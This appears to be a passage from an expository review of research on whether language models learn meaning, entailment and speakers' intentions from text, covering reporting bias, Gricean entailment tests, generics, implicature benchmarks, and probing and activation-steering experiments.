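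A better learner could use other parts of the text, such as an encyclopedia entry on ripening or a comparison of someone's hair to a banana. To test whether models do this, researchers have asked them about the colours of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that reporting bias harmed language models' knowledge of colour, and concluded that it inherently limits models trained only on text. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), the models' answers were closer to how often Wikipedia mentions an attribute than to people's judgements of colour. Models also trained on images did better than text-only ones, but larger models did no better than smaller ones.

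Earlier studies had repeatedly found that small models such as GPT-2 made reporting bias worse. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3. They concluded that very large models trained on language alone can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, specifically those that come from which words appear near each other. This counts against the idea that the bias sets a fixed limit on text-only learning, at least for colour. Colour is a favourable case, though, because the colour of most common objects has probably been written down somewhere.

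Everyday events are harder, since there are so many of them and few are worth reporting. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared impossible events with unlikely ones. "The tea drank Ana" is impossible, while "The toddler made the tea" is only unlikely. The study attributes models' difficulty in telling likely events from unlikely ones partly to reporting bias. Unlikely events are often newsworthy, so people may write about them more than about ordinary ones. People who learn from language can have the same gaps. The study cites evidence that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals are consistent with the inadequate information in what sighted people say.

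Missing facts of this kind make it harder for a reader to infer what someone means. Ana could not have understood Ben's hint without knowing that people make tea with hot water. If writers leave out such facts because everybody knows them, a text-only model may be unable to understand hints that depend on them. But the omissions also follow a pattern. A model that predicts text well has to learn that people mention a banana's colour when it is unusual, and this is knowledge about how people communicate.

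More recently, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) measured these omissions in captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, they used Grice's maxims to predict what people would leave out when describing a picture. Hardly anyone looking at a photograph of a dog and a cat would write "there are no parrots", and few would write "six cats" when "a group of cats" will do. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, actually described where one thing was in relation to another. The figures were 0.1% for negation, 0.2% for what came before or after the moment in the picture, and 1.7% for counting.

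Kamath and colleagues asked participants to caption 100 images to find out whether people couldn't describe these things or just saw no reason to. Under the instructions from an existing dataset, 2% of the captions contained a negation and 2% described what came before or after. When the researchers asked for this information in the instructions, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. People could supply it, so its absence from ordinary captions results from how people communicate.

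More of the same data did not make up for the omissions. Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, more data and larger models did not improve performance on spatial or temporal relations. They helped somewhat with counting and hardly at all with negation. Kamath and colleagues argue that scale cannot solve the problem, because people leave out the same things however many captions researchers collect. This is persuasive for web captions, but OpenCLIP is not a text-only model, and ordinary text contains far more words like "not" and "before" than captions do. The study's general point still applies to both kinds of data, since collecting more of what people write does not supply what they choose to leave out.

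### Conversation that never becomes text

People don't write down most of what they say to each other. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on Schneier on Security, argues that language models learn from writing and from scripted speech in films and television, with minimal access to unscripted conversation. Social media keeps a permanent record of a quarrel but not of the phone call in which the two people make up. The essay compares this with surviving Latin texts. Cicero wrote 10% of them, but his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of "republic", which makes the Romans in general seem more concerned about their republic than they may have been. The essay does not measure how much conversation any model's training data contain, but a base model that learned mostly from writing and scripted speech could get a similarly distorted picture of how people talk.

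Recordings could fill some of the gap, but there are too few. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025), a survey of models that listen and speak, reports a shortage of large collections of spoken dialogue. Developers often make their own by running written dialogues through speech software, so the result sounds like conversation but has the content of writing. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) found that two of the largest and most varied public collections of English speech, one of people reading aloud and one of conversation, covered a narrower range of subjects than pretraining text. Schneier on Security points out that collecting private conversations on a large scale would also cause serious privacy problems.

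A transcript loses some of what a listener uses. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* lists tone of voice and gesture among the information that writing does not straightforwardly record. Part of what a text-only model lacks is therefore in the utterance itself rather than the context. Someone who hears Ben through a wall may know from his voice that he is warning a child, so they can infer more than someone who reads the same words.

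The same work describes repair, in which people notice a misunderstanding and correct it, as an essential part of conversation. Cheng and Cotterell leave repair out of their model, which covers a single turn between people who share the same context. Repair could be especially useful to a language model learning about intent. If Ana starts looking for cups and Ben says, "No, I meant don't touch it," he has put his intention into words. Such exchanges occur in writing, for example when people argue in online comments. But two people in a kitchen can clear up a misunderstanding with a glance, which won't appear in a text corpus.

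Some communities are almost entirely missing from the text that models train on. *The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* counts 7,168 living languages, of which 4,178 use a writing system. No sign language has a widely used written form. Speakers of a widely written language can be missing too. *Data Caricatures* (2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for African American Language and found it in as few as 0.007% of documents. Many of those documents misrepresented how people speak it or reinforced stereotypes. A base model trained on such a corpus has little reliable evidence of what these speakers mean, and adding more documents of the same kind would also add more misrepresentations and stereotypes.

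## Whether entailment can be recovered from which sentences occur together

Writers leave out what their readers already know, which hides many facts from a model that learns from text but might also reveal something about meaning. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is much more likely to add "One is orange" than "I have a cat", which would tell the listener nothing new because the first sentence entails it. If people reliably avoid saying what they have already conveyed, the sentences they don't put together are a clue to which sentences entail which.

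The idea that entailment can be recovered from which sentences occur together comes from a proof that William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen published in 2022. The learner in that proof has only the probabilities of texts, whereas the learner in Merrill's 2021 proof about a secret number in Python programs could ask which expressions had the same value. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on real language models.

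### Speakers who choose true sentences at random

The proof starts with speakers who know the state of the world and pick their sentences at random from all the true ones, regardless of what they have already said. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. With these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx)

For example, suppose that Ana has either one cat or two, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. Let x be "I have at least two cats" and y be "I have at least one cat". The only other thing she can produce is an end marker, which closes the text and counts as true in every world. If she has one cat, only y and the end marker are true, so she chooses each with probability 1/2. If she has two cats, all three are true, so she chooses each with probability 1/3. Averaging over the two worlds gives:

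p(xy) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/18

p(xx) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/18

p(yx) = 1/2 × (1/2 × 0) + 1/2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/18

p(yy) = 1/2 × (1/2 × 1/2) + 1/2 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 13/72

Since p(xy) equals p(xx), having at least two cats entails having at least one. In the other direction, p(yx) and p(yy) differ by 1/8, so having at least one cat does not entail having at least two. The whole difference comes from the world with one cat, where y is true and x is false. The method works in general because p(xx) exceeds p(xy) only if x is true and y is false in some possible world, and entailment means that there is no such world.

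Bender and Koller's octopus could do this calculation if it knew the exact probabilities. It would learn that one string entails another, but not that either is about cats. The answers would be the same in the imaginary world with the same corpus as ours, so the proof doesn't count against the claim that text alone cannot connect words to the world. It does show that text can contain more information than which words are used in similar ways. This matters if, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, much of meaning consists of relations like entailment.

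### Speakers who avoid redundancy

Real people do not choose true sentences at random. The main theorem is about Gricean speakers, idealised speakers who say what is true and informative at the least cost and never gain anything by repeating what they have already established. After saying x, a Gricean speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(information − cost)

The information is what a listener who has already heard x would learn from y. It is zero if y adds nothing and negative if y is false. The cost is higher for longer or more complex sentences. Together, information and cost represent most of Grice's maxims.

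With these speakers, the test for whether x entails y becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ is the end marker. Each side compares how often speakers say y with how often they stop. On the right, they have just said y, so saying it again is pure redundancy, and the ratio shows how rarely they waste a sentence of that cost. If the ratio after x is the same, then y is equally wasteful there, which suggests that x has already told the listener everything that y would.

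Suppose speakers who have just said "I have a cat" repeat it once for every 1,000 times they stop there. If speakers who have just said "I have two cats" also add "I have a cat" once for every 1,000 times they stop, the two sides are equal, so under the test "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Now suppose speakers add "One is orange" to "I have two cats" once for every ten times they stop, but repeat "One is orange" only once for every 1,000 times they stop. The left side is then 100 times the right side, so under the test "I have two cats" does not entail "One is orange".

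The two sides always match when x entails y, but Merrill and his co-authors noted in an erratum that they can also match without entailment, in rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other. If y is hardly ever true after x, speakers seldom get the chance to say it, but when it is true, it is so informative that they are very likely to say it. These two effects can cancel out.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Listeners take in every sentence the first time, and a sentence takes the same effort to say whatever came before it. Speakers try to be informative in general rather than about a particular question, so the model doesn't explain why Ben would answer Ana by mentioning the kettle. The test can recover what his sentence entails but was not designed to recover what he implied.

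A further theorem doesn't require speakers to be Gricean. It shows that the probabilities of texts determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, provided that a difference in the relation always changes the probability of at least one text. That condition is easy to accept for entailment, since what sentences mean affects what people say. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to work out the relation, and it cannot guarantee that a computer could.

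### Counting sentences and generalising from them

Nobody knows the exact probabilities of texts. They can be estimated by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs in a large corpus, but most pairs never occur. The 2022 proof includes an estimate of how many sentences would guarantee reasonably accurate results. For four-word sentences, it is about 10¹⁰, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and for ten-word sentences it is about 10¹⁷, ten million times as much. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, assuming a writer chooses among about 20 equally likely words at each point.

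These figures are enough to guarantee a good estimate, so a particular pair might need less. They also apply only to counting, whereas a language model can give a sensible probability to a sentence it has never seen, so it might succeed where counting fails.

Generalising helped in a small simulation. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen created a language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, and generated up to 10 million texts from a Gricean speaker. They estimated the probabilities both by counting whole texts and by training a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it. Under both methods, entailed pairs came much closer than other pairs to satisfying the equation. The trigram model separated the two kinds of pair better with the same amount of data, and was less affected by longer texts.

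The test needs p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. Gricean speakers hardly ever do this, so badly misjudging p(yy) would barely raise the average loss of a model trained on real language. Such a model could predict ordinary text extremely well and still get p(yy) wrong. The 2022 proof therefore shows that an ideal model would contain the information about entailment, but the accompanying analysis gives a reason to doubt that real training would put it there. This is a small case of learning misalignment, because the training objective gives almost no weight to a probability that the test needs.

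### A test that works in reverse

To find out whether it would work anyway, Merrill and colleagues took the logarithm of each side of the equation and subtracted the right from the left:

score = log [p(xy) / p(x$)] − log [p(yy) / p(y$)]

The theory predicts a score near zero when x entails y. In the earlier example, "I have a cat" scores 0 after "I have two cats", while "One is orange" scores about 4.6.

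They used four broad collections of sentence pairs, built with help from crowd workers, that record whether the first sentence entails the second. They calculated the scores with the base models GPT-2, OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, and with two post-trained families, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The scores separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than chance on all four collections, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. However, the entailed pairs had higher scores than the others, the opposite of what the theory had predicted, so the test worked only when its sign was reversed.

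The pattern was much the same when the researchers removed contradictions from the other pairs, leaving only those in which the second sentence might or might not be true. People rarely contradict themselves from one sentence to the next, so some reversal would be unsurprising if the other pairs were mostly contradictions.

The reversed test generally worked better with models that predicted text better. Its results also improved during the training of Pythia-12B, another base model, rising sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can make a model sensitive to entailment, or at least to something closely associated with it.

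Shared vocabulary might explain why the reversed test can detect entailment. A sentence that follows from another often reuses its words, and a model could assign it a high probability for that reason alone. One of the narrower sets that Merrill and colleagues built from templates makes this explanation less plausible. In that set, "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", although both use the same number of words from the original. The reversed test could detect entailment here too, as it could with quantifiers such as "all" and "some". However, the templates are simple and may contain shortcuts of their own.

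The results for logical connectives matched the original theory. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". The entailed sentences scored lower, as they would if the models had learned that people seldom follow a definite statement with a vaguer one. Numbers, as in "at least two" and "at least one", mostly showed the same pattern. So neither a single rule about avoiding redundancy nor its reverse fits all of the results.

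Merrill and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each of the four probabilities. On the broad collections, it gave p(xy) and p(x$) weights with the same signs as in the reversed test, and gave less weight to p(yy) and p(y$). They suggest that transformers may overestimate p(yy) because these models tend to copy recent text. If so, the earlier worry about p(yy) was justified, but the other probabilities were informative enough for the test to detect entailment.

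### How often people say what they have already implied

The reversal could mean that people are less like Gricean speakers than the theory assumes. To find out how often people write something redundant, Merrill and colleagues took six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and a question-and-answer site. They used two classifiers to test whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, kept the cases that both classified as entailment, and removed the mistakes by hand. The proportion of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. These are underestimates if the classifiers missed some cases.

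For comparison, Merrill and colleagues estimated how often a Gricean speaker would be redundant. They assumed that whenever the speaker could say something redundant, at least one other sentence of the same length would convey 10 nats of information (about 14.4 bits). The speaker would then choose the redundant sentence at most e⁻¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.0045%. They round this to 10⁻⁵, which is 0.001%. Even compared with 0.0045%, real writers were redundant about 50 to 400 times as often.

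The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the alternative conveys 10 nats. If it conveyed only 6, the limit would be 0.25%, enough to account for the Wikipedia figure. Merrill and colleagues based the assumption on Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of the information in English text, which counts the choice of words as well as what they mean. On the other hand, a speaker usually has many informative things to say, and each extra alternative makes redundancy less likely. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the examples Merrill and colleagues found leave little doubt that people often write entailed sentences on purpose.

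About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated something. One reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. A reviewer described at length what was wrong with some oysters before calling them disappointing, and a Wikipedia article went through the evidence about a fossil animal before stating which group it probably belonged to. In each case the reader could in principle have worked out the last sentence, but the writer had a reason to include it.

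Speakers might repeat important things in case a listener misses them the first time. Merrill and colleagues corrected the test for this by repeating the first sentence several times before the second, so that even an inattentive listener would have taken it in. If this caution had caused the reversal, the corrected test should have worked in the original direction, but it still worked only in reverse. Its accuracy improved somewhat, but adding blank space of the same length helped almost as much, so the improvement probably came from giving the model more tokens in which to compute.

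They think explanations are a more likely cause. In the original theory, a sentence costs the same wherever it appears. But a conclusion is easier to understand after the reasons for it, so a speaker may be more willing to state it there. Let Δ(x, y) be the amount by which hearing x first reduces the cost of y. The score then becomes:

score = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

E(x, y) is the score that the original theory would give. If x helps a listener process y, then Δ(x, y), the reduction in processing effort, is large, and entailed pairs can score higher than other pairs. This may also explain why the connectives were different. "I saw James" does nothing to prepare a listener for the name Olivia, so Δ(x, y) should be small.

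As a check, Merrill and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences. "Olivia lives in Paris" entails "Olivia lives in France", but the explanation should work less well if "James lives in Tokyo" comes between them. As they added more unrelated sentences, the score fell in all the largest models, which have about 70 billion parameters, but less consistently in smaller ones. The researchers call this weak evidence. A model might also give "Olivia" a lower probability just because other names have intervened. They acknowledge that they haven't specified exactly what reduces the effort of producing a sentence, and that the reversal could come from errors in the models' probabilities rather than people's habits.

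Their results still support the view that base models learn how people actually write rather than how ideal communicators would write. A model that had learned only Grice's principles would predict text worse, because people explain more than they need to and spell out their conclusions. But people also write conclusions that do not follow from their reasons, and a model that predicts text well should assign many of these a high probability too. A user who wants to know whether a conclusion follows needs the model to distinguish conclusions that follow from those that do not. The researchers could do this better than chance using the models' probabilities, but only after labelled examples had shown them which test result indicated entailment.

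There seems to be no direct replication of the reversed test on newer models. The closest later evidence comes from *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which studied when people and models repeat an item in a list of alternatives. The second "France" in "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" is redundant, unless she is choosing between studying law in France or Spain and studying medicine in Germany or France. Twelve language models, including several sizes of Pythia, generally repeated the country when the repetition had a purpose and avoided it otherwise. Models with fewer than 400 million parameters did worse, and the smallest sometimes copied the preceding country, producing "Germany or Germany". The task is much narrower than entailment, but the results suggest that larger models can distinguish useful repetition from useless repetition.

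### Distinctions that grammar does not mark

Generic sentences are another test of how much meaning a model can learn from text. "Airplanes have wings" and "Airplanes have passengers" have the same grammatical form, and people accept both. But people think an airplane has wings because it is an airplane, whereas they think it just usually has passengers. Some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn this distinction between principled and statistical properties by association, because the sentences do not mark it.

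In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) asked 84 people to rate such sentences from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). When the sentences began with "Because they are airplanes", the average rating fell from 2.9 to 2.6 for the one about wings and from 1.8 to 0.6 for the one about passengers. Across 208 sentences, ratings still differed between the two kinds of property after the researchers controlled for how common each property was.

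Six small text-trained models, including BERT and GPT-2, did not show this pattern. They represented "airplanes" as more similar to "have wings" than to "have passengers", but the difference between principled and statistical properties largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for how common each property was. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings in the same way they had asked people. GPT-3.5 barely distinguished the two kinds of property, but GPT-4 distinguished them clearly.

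The result shows that a system trained largely on language can make the distinction, but not that predicting text taught it to. Hu and colleagues take it as proof that a model can learn the distinction from language alone. Their comparison doesn't prove this, because they measured similarity in the small models but asked the large ones direct questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been through post-training.

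Newer models make a similar distinction at much smaller sizes. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied twelve post-trained models, six of which had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every model rated properties that are part of what a thing is as more characteristic of it than properties that are merely common. In almost every model, these ratings helped to predict which generics it accepted, even after the researchers controlled for how common a property was and how well it distinguished the group from others. Most of the larger models, like people, rejected "Canadians are right-handed", although most Canadians are.

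The factors behind the models' judgements differed in some respects from those in the standard account of human judgement. On that account, people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", which is true of few mosquitoes, partly because the property is so striking. The models identified the property as striking, but this did not count in favour of accepting the sentence. Acceptance depended most on whether the models classified a statement as factually accurate, and much of the influence of the other factors came through that classification.

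Abassy and colleagues also changed the smaller models' activations to test whether the models used this information. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with a characteristic property made the models rate generics as more acceptable, and the direction for factual accuracy generally had the largest effect. The probabilities the smaller models assigned to generics, measured without asking a question, matched people's ratings less well than the models' answers did. The researchers think this is probably because word frequency and reporting bias also affect a sentence's probability.

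## Whether trained models work out what a speaker intends, and act on it

A model could learn everything that "The kettle is hot" entails and still not recognise that Ben is offering tea when he says it. Researchers have tested in three ways whether models infer what a speaker intends. They ask a model to choose what a speaker meant from several answers, look for the speaker's intention in its activations, or send it a message that contains a hint and see how it replies.

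A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In an example from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a user asks GPT-3, "Have you seen my phone?" and it replies, "Yes, I have seen your phone." In a quiz about hints, the same model, the post-trained text-davinci-002, picked the intended meaning 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Picking the intended meaning

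Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks whether Juan can come to her party on Friday, and he responds, "I have to work." The researchers wrote two versions of this exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes", and a model passed if it gave the "no" version a higher probability. This method suits base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions. People answered 86.2% of the items correctly on average.

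The researchers compared base models with models trained further on conversations or instructions. Some developers had written one instruction for each collection of examples, while others had used a different one for every example.

| Training after pretraining | Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| None | Cohere base (52 billion) | 58.5% | 65.1% |
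| Conversations | BlenderBot | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| One instruction per collection | Flan-T5 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| One instruction per example | Cohere-command (52 billion) | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| One instruction per example | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

The two Cohere models make the best comparison, because Cohere made one by tuning the other. They scored almost the same without examples, but the tuned model scored ten points higher with five. The examples probably taught it the format of the test rather than how to infer what a speaker means, since its accuracy did not fall when the researchers gave the examples random answers. Instruction tuning seems to have helped, but the scores without examples partly measure whether a model can identify what the test requires.

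GPT-4 scored 86.5%, matching the human average, when the prompt also showed it how to reason before answering. One exchange it had consistently got wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" followed by "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is a bus. With reasoning, GPT-4 got this right in five of the six wordings the researchers tried. Its advantage over Cohere-command came mostly from replies that need little context, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?" The two models did about equally well on replies like "I've gotta get up early", which means "no" only if the question was something like an invitation to stay for a drink.

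A yes-or-no test reveals little about why a model went wrong. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions in which each wrong answer represented a different mistake. In one story, Nate is about to leave the house when his wife points at a full bag of garbage and asks, "Are you going out?" She wants him to take the garbage with him. One wrong answer is the literal one, that she wants to know his plans, and another is that she wants him to bring his friends over. The best models did well overall and, like people, tended to choose the literal answer when they were wrong. They did poorly on humour, irony and replies that openly break Grice's maxims.

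Hu, Floyd and colleagues suggest that a model might learn indirect requests from what follows them in text. Writers rarely explain that "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window, but they may go on to say that someone closed it. The study can't show whether predicting text is enough to learn this, though, because the only base model it tested was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

### What pretraining contributes

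In 2022, Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet taught models to work out what a speaker intends. Extrapolating from GPT-3, they estimated that a base model would need 642 billion parameters to match people. Base models have since improved a good deal without growing that large. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues ran the same test on newer base models, without examples in the prompt. OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%. Even Qwen3-0.6B scored 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3, which has about 290 times as many parameters.

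Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the amount and quality of the pretraining text, which for the Qwen3 models came to 36 trillion tokens. The improvement is good evidence that text prediction can teach a model to interpret hints, at least when the choice is between yes and no. However, the exchanges come from a collection published in 2020, so newer models may have trained on some of them, which could explain part of the improvement.

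Yu and colleagues also built a test that requires an explanation. Someone leaving work on a Friday asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague could answer with a plain yes and admit to having slacked off lately, or could reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model has to explain what the speaker is doing with each one and why someone might prefer it. GPT-4.1 then scored the explanation out of ten by comparing it with a reference answer.

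Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged around 6. Instruction tuning raised the scores, and preference tuning raised them further, generally to 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the explanations of the preference-tuned OLMo-2-7B over those of its base version 89% of the time. But the base version of OLMo-2-32B beat the instruction-tuned version in 57% of comparisons.

These figures probably exaggerate how much post-training improves understanding, because it also teaches models to write explanations that a judge rates highly. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1, but they may have been rewarding good writing too. GPT-4o also made up both the replies and the reference answers, and three of the researchers kept the ones they considered accurate, so no real speaker had the intentions in question.

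Models can also do well on such tests by guessing. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), researchers removed the speaker's words from the questions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still answered every question about "some" correctly, apparently because they expected the answer to be "not all" anyway. So they may have learned what is usually true without inferring anything from what the speaker said.

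For conversational hints like Ben's, GPT-5.4 Thinking had the best model score on invented exchanges, 0.81, while people scored 0.91. On natural exchanges, Llama 3.3 70B had the best model score, 0.60, while people scored 0.78. The lower human score suggests that some of the natural exchanges had more than one reasonable interpretation.

### Clues and silences

Speakers often want to convey something more precise than yes or no. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested this with a party game in which a speaker sees a scale, such as hot to cold, and a target number from 0 to 100. The speaker gives a short clue, and a listener guesses the number. For a target of 70, one person gave the clue "Early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. The researchers collected 40 guesses for each of 100 clues and compared them with the guesses of post-trained models.

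The strongest models got about as close to the target as people did. The average guesses of the best model in each family usually correlated with people's at above 0.9. But the models' guesses were less spread out than people's, clustering around a few values. So a model that interprets a clue correctly on average may still underestimate how much people's interpretations could vary.

The models were worse at giving clues. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B suggested "Jeans", and people's guesses averaged 84. A person's clue for the same target, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59. The researchers got better clues by having the model propose 32 of them and then weighting each one by how well a listener would do with it:

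P(clue | target) ∝ P_speaker(clue | target) × P_listener(target | clue)

The first factor is how likely the model is to offer the clue. The second is how likely a model acting as the listener is to guess the target from it. Suppose the speaker is three times as likely to say "Jeans" as "Novella", but the listener gives the target, 60, a probability of 0.02 after "Jeans" and 0.12 after "Novella". The weights are 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 and 1 × 0.12 = 0.12, so "Novella" becomes twice as likely as "Jeans". The method did choose "Novella" in this case, and people's guesses averaged 49.

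When people were the listeners, this weighting reduced the average error from 15.5 points to 11.9, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. When Qwen3 32B was the listener, the weighted clues did better than the human ones, with an error of 7.7 against 9.9. A model can apparently interpret clues from a copy of itself better than clues from people, so it is risky to use a model to judge how well it communicates.

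People can also hint without saying anything. In *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, Eo and Lim (2026) tested post-trained models on replies that consisted only of silence, a facial expression or a movement. They wrote silence as three dots, facial expressions as emojis, and movements as descriptions such as "(Points to the broken laptop.)" In one example, A asks B for help with moving house at the weekend, and B does not answer. The model has to choose among five interpretations, and the correct one is that B is indirectly refusing.

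The models' average accuracy was 0.45 for silence, 0.51 for facial expressions and 0.67 for movements. Eo and Lim report a human score of 0.91, both for silence and for all the non-verbal replies together. The models did much better when the hint was in words, as when B refuses indirectly by saying "Oh, my legs hurt". Most models recognised such hints about as often as people did. Llama 3B scored 0.96 on spoken hints and 0.37 on non-verbal ones. OpenAI's o3, one of the newest models in the study, scored 0.96 and 0.73.

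More than half of the models' errors were choices such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it," which is true but doesn't explain what B means. The models may have chosen a safe description over an interpretation, rather than misunderstood the silence. Consistent with this, several worked examples in the prompt considerably improved the larger models' results, especially o3's. Step-by-step reasoning was less reliable. It helped Llama 70B but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 0.3.

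The prompt also told the models to assume that both people were taking part in the conversation in good faith. Without this instruction, accuracy fell in all four models that Eo and Lim tried. In real life, someone who doesn't reply to a message may be refusing or may be asleep.

### Finding the speaker's wish inside the model

A wrong answer on any of these tests could mean that a model has missed the speaker's intention, or that it has represented the intention but failed to use it. Kwon (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *They Infer What You Meant*, using messages from people who had made something. The messages end with the same words whether the sender wants recognition or criticism, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The earlier words show that the sender wants recognition in half of the messages ("I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud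 of this one") and criticism in the other half ("Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish").

Kwon recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 3 billion parameters, just before it began its reply, and trained a probe to predict from them which of the two wishes the sender had. Kwon had written eight versions of each wish. The probe always trained on seven and classified messages that used the eighth, with an accuracy of 1.00. A classifier that used only word counts scored 0.48, about chance, so the probe was not just relying on familiar words.

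The probe also reached 1.00 in five other post-trained models, and 0.99 in the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon takes the base-model result as support for Andreas's argument that a text predictor comes to represent the person behind the text. But a sender who writes "Be blunt" has stated what they want, so a model that understood the conventional meaning of that sentence could distinguish the two groups of messages without inferring anything else about the sender.

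Kwon therefore wrote messages that didn't state what the sender wanted. A sender who says the birdhouse is a present for their mother probably wants recognition, while one who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants criticism. Probes in the six post-trained models distinguished the two with accuracies of 0.87 to 0.95. Word counts alone gave 0.65, partly because messages about presents and portfolios use different words. The probes might also have been detecting warmth, so Kwon trained some on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones, where their accuracies of 0.63 to 0.83 were still better than chance.

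In another set of messages, the sender had a problem and wanted either sympathy or a solution, again without saying which. Probes scored between 0.71 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 for word counts. The probes scored highest when the models had the least to infer, and the 0.99 in the base models comes from messages that state the wish. The study is therefore better evidence that pretraining teaches a model to register what a sender asks for than that it teaches the model to infer a wish from a hint like Ben's.

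### Acting on the speaker's wish

Qwen2.5-3B often failed to honour the wish that the probe had found in its activations. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback or help. Only 39 of 60 replies (65%) did so. One of the others included the line "I'm here to help you with any feedback or guidance you need." Kwon used a list of words to identify such offers, then checked a sample of the results with two other people. Their majority verdict agreed with the word list in 88% of cases.

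Three of the six models showed this failure, scoring between 0.57 and 0.65, while the other three scored between 0.82 and 0.93. All three that failed had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but so did two of the three that did well. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.78, so it still offered unwanted feedback more than a fifth of the time.

Since a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, Kwon also changed the activations while Qwen2.5-3B was writing its reply:

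h′ = h + c × n × v

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is a unit vector in the direction the probe associated with wanting recognition, n is the average size of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. The proportion of replies that honoured the wish rose from 0.65 to 0.82 with c at 0.5, and to 0.98 with c at 1. At 1.5 the replies became incoherent.

This shows that the direction can affect the reply, but it is weaker evidence that the model already had the information and was failing to use it. At the strength that gave 0.98, the added vector was as large as the layer's typical activations. Kwon also had to search for a layer where the method worked. Adding the vector at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, left the score at 0.67, while adding it at layer 30 succeeded. Kwon's explanation is that the model represents the wish several layers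 before that representation can affect the reply. The same delay might occur with information the model does act on, and Kwon acknowledges that the study didn't make this comparison.

Pushing the activations in a random direction could also change how often the model offered feedback. For each direction, Kwon pushed the activations both ways as the model replied to 24 messages, then compared how many replies offered feedback. The difference was 14 replies for the probe's direction and 13 for the most effective of 48 random directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 16 and 15. In the messages about sympathy and solutions, some random directions worked better than the probe's, and Kwon reports that experiment as a failure.

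The push also affected people who had asked for criticism. In the two Qwen models that had shown the failure, it cut the share of these people who received feedback from about 80% to about 10%. The vector may simply suppress feedback, but the same drop would occur if it convinced the models that every sender wanted recognition. Kwon argues against the first interpretation because the vector was nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated replies with feedback from replies without it.

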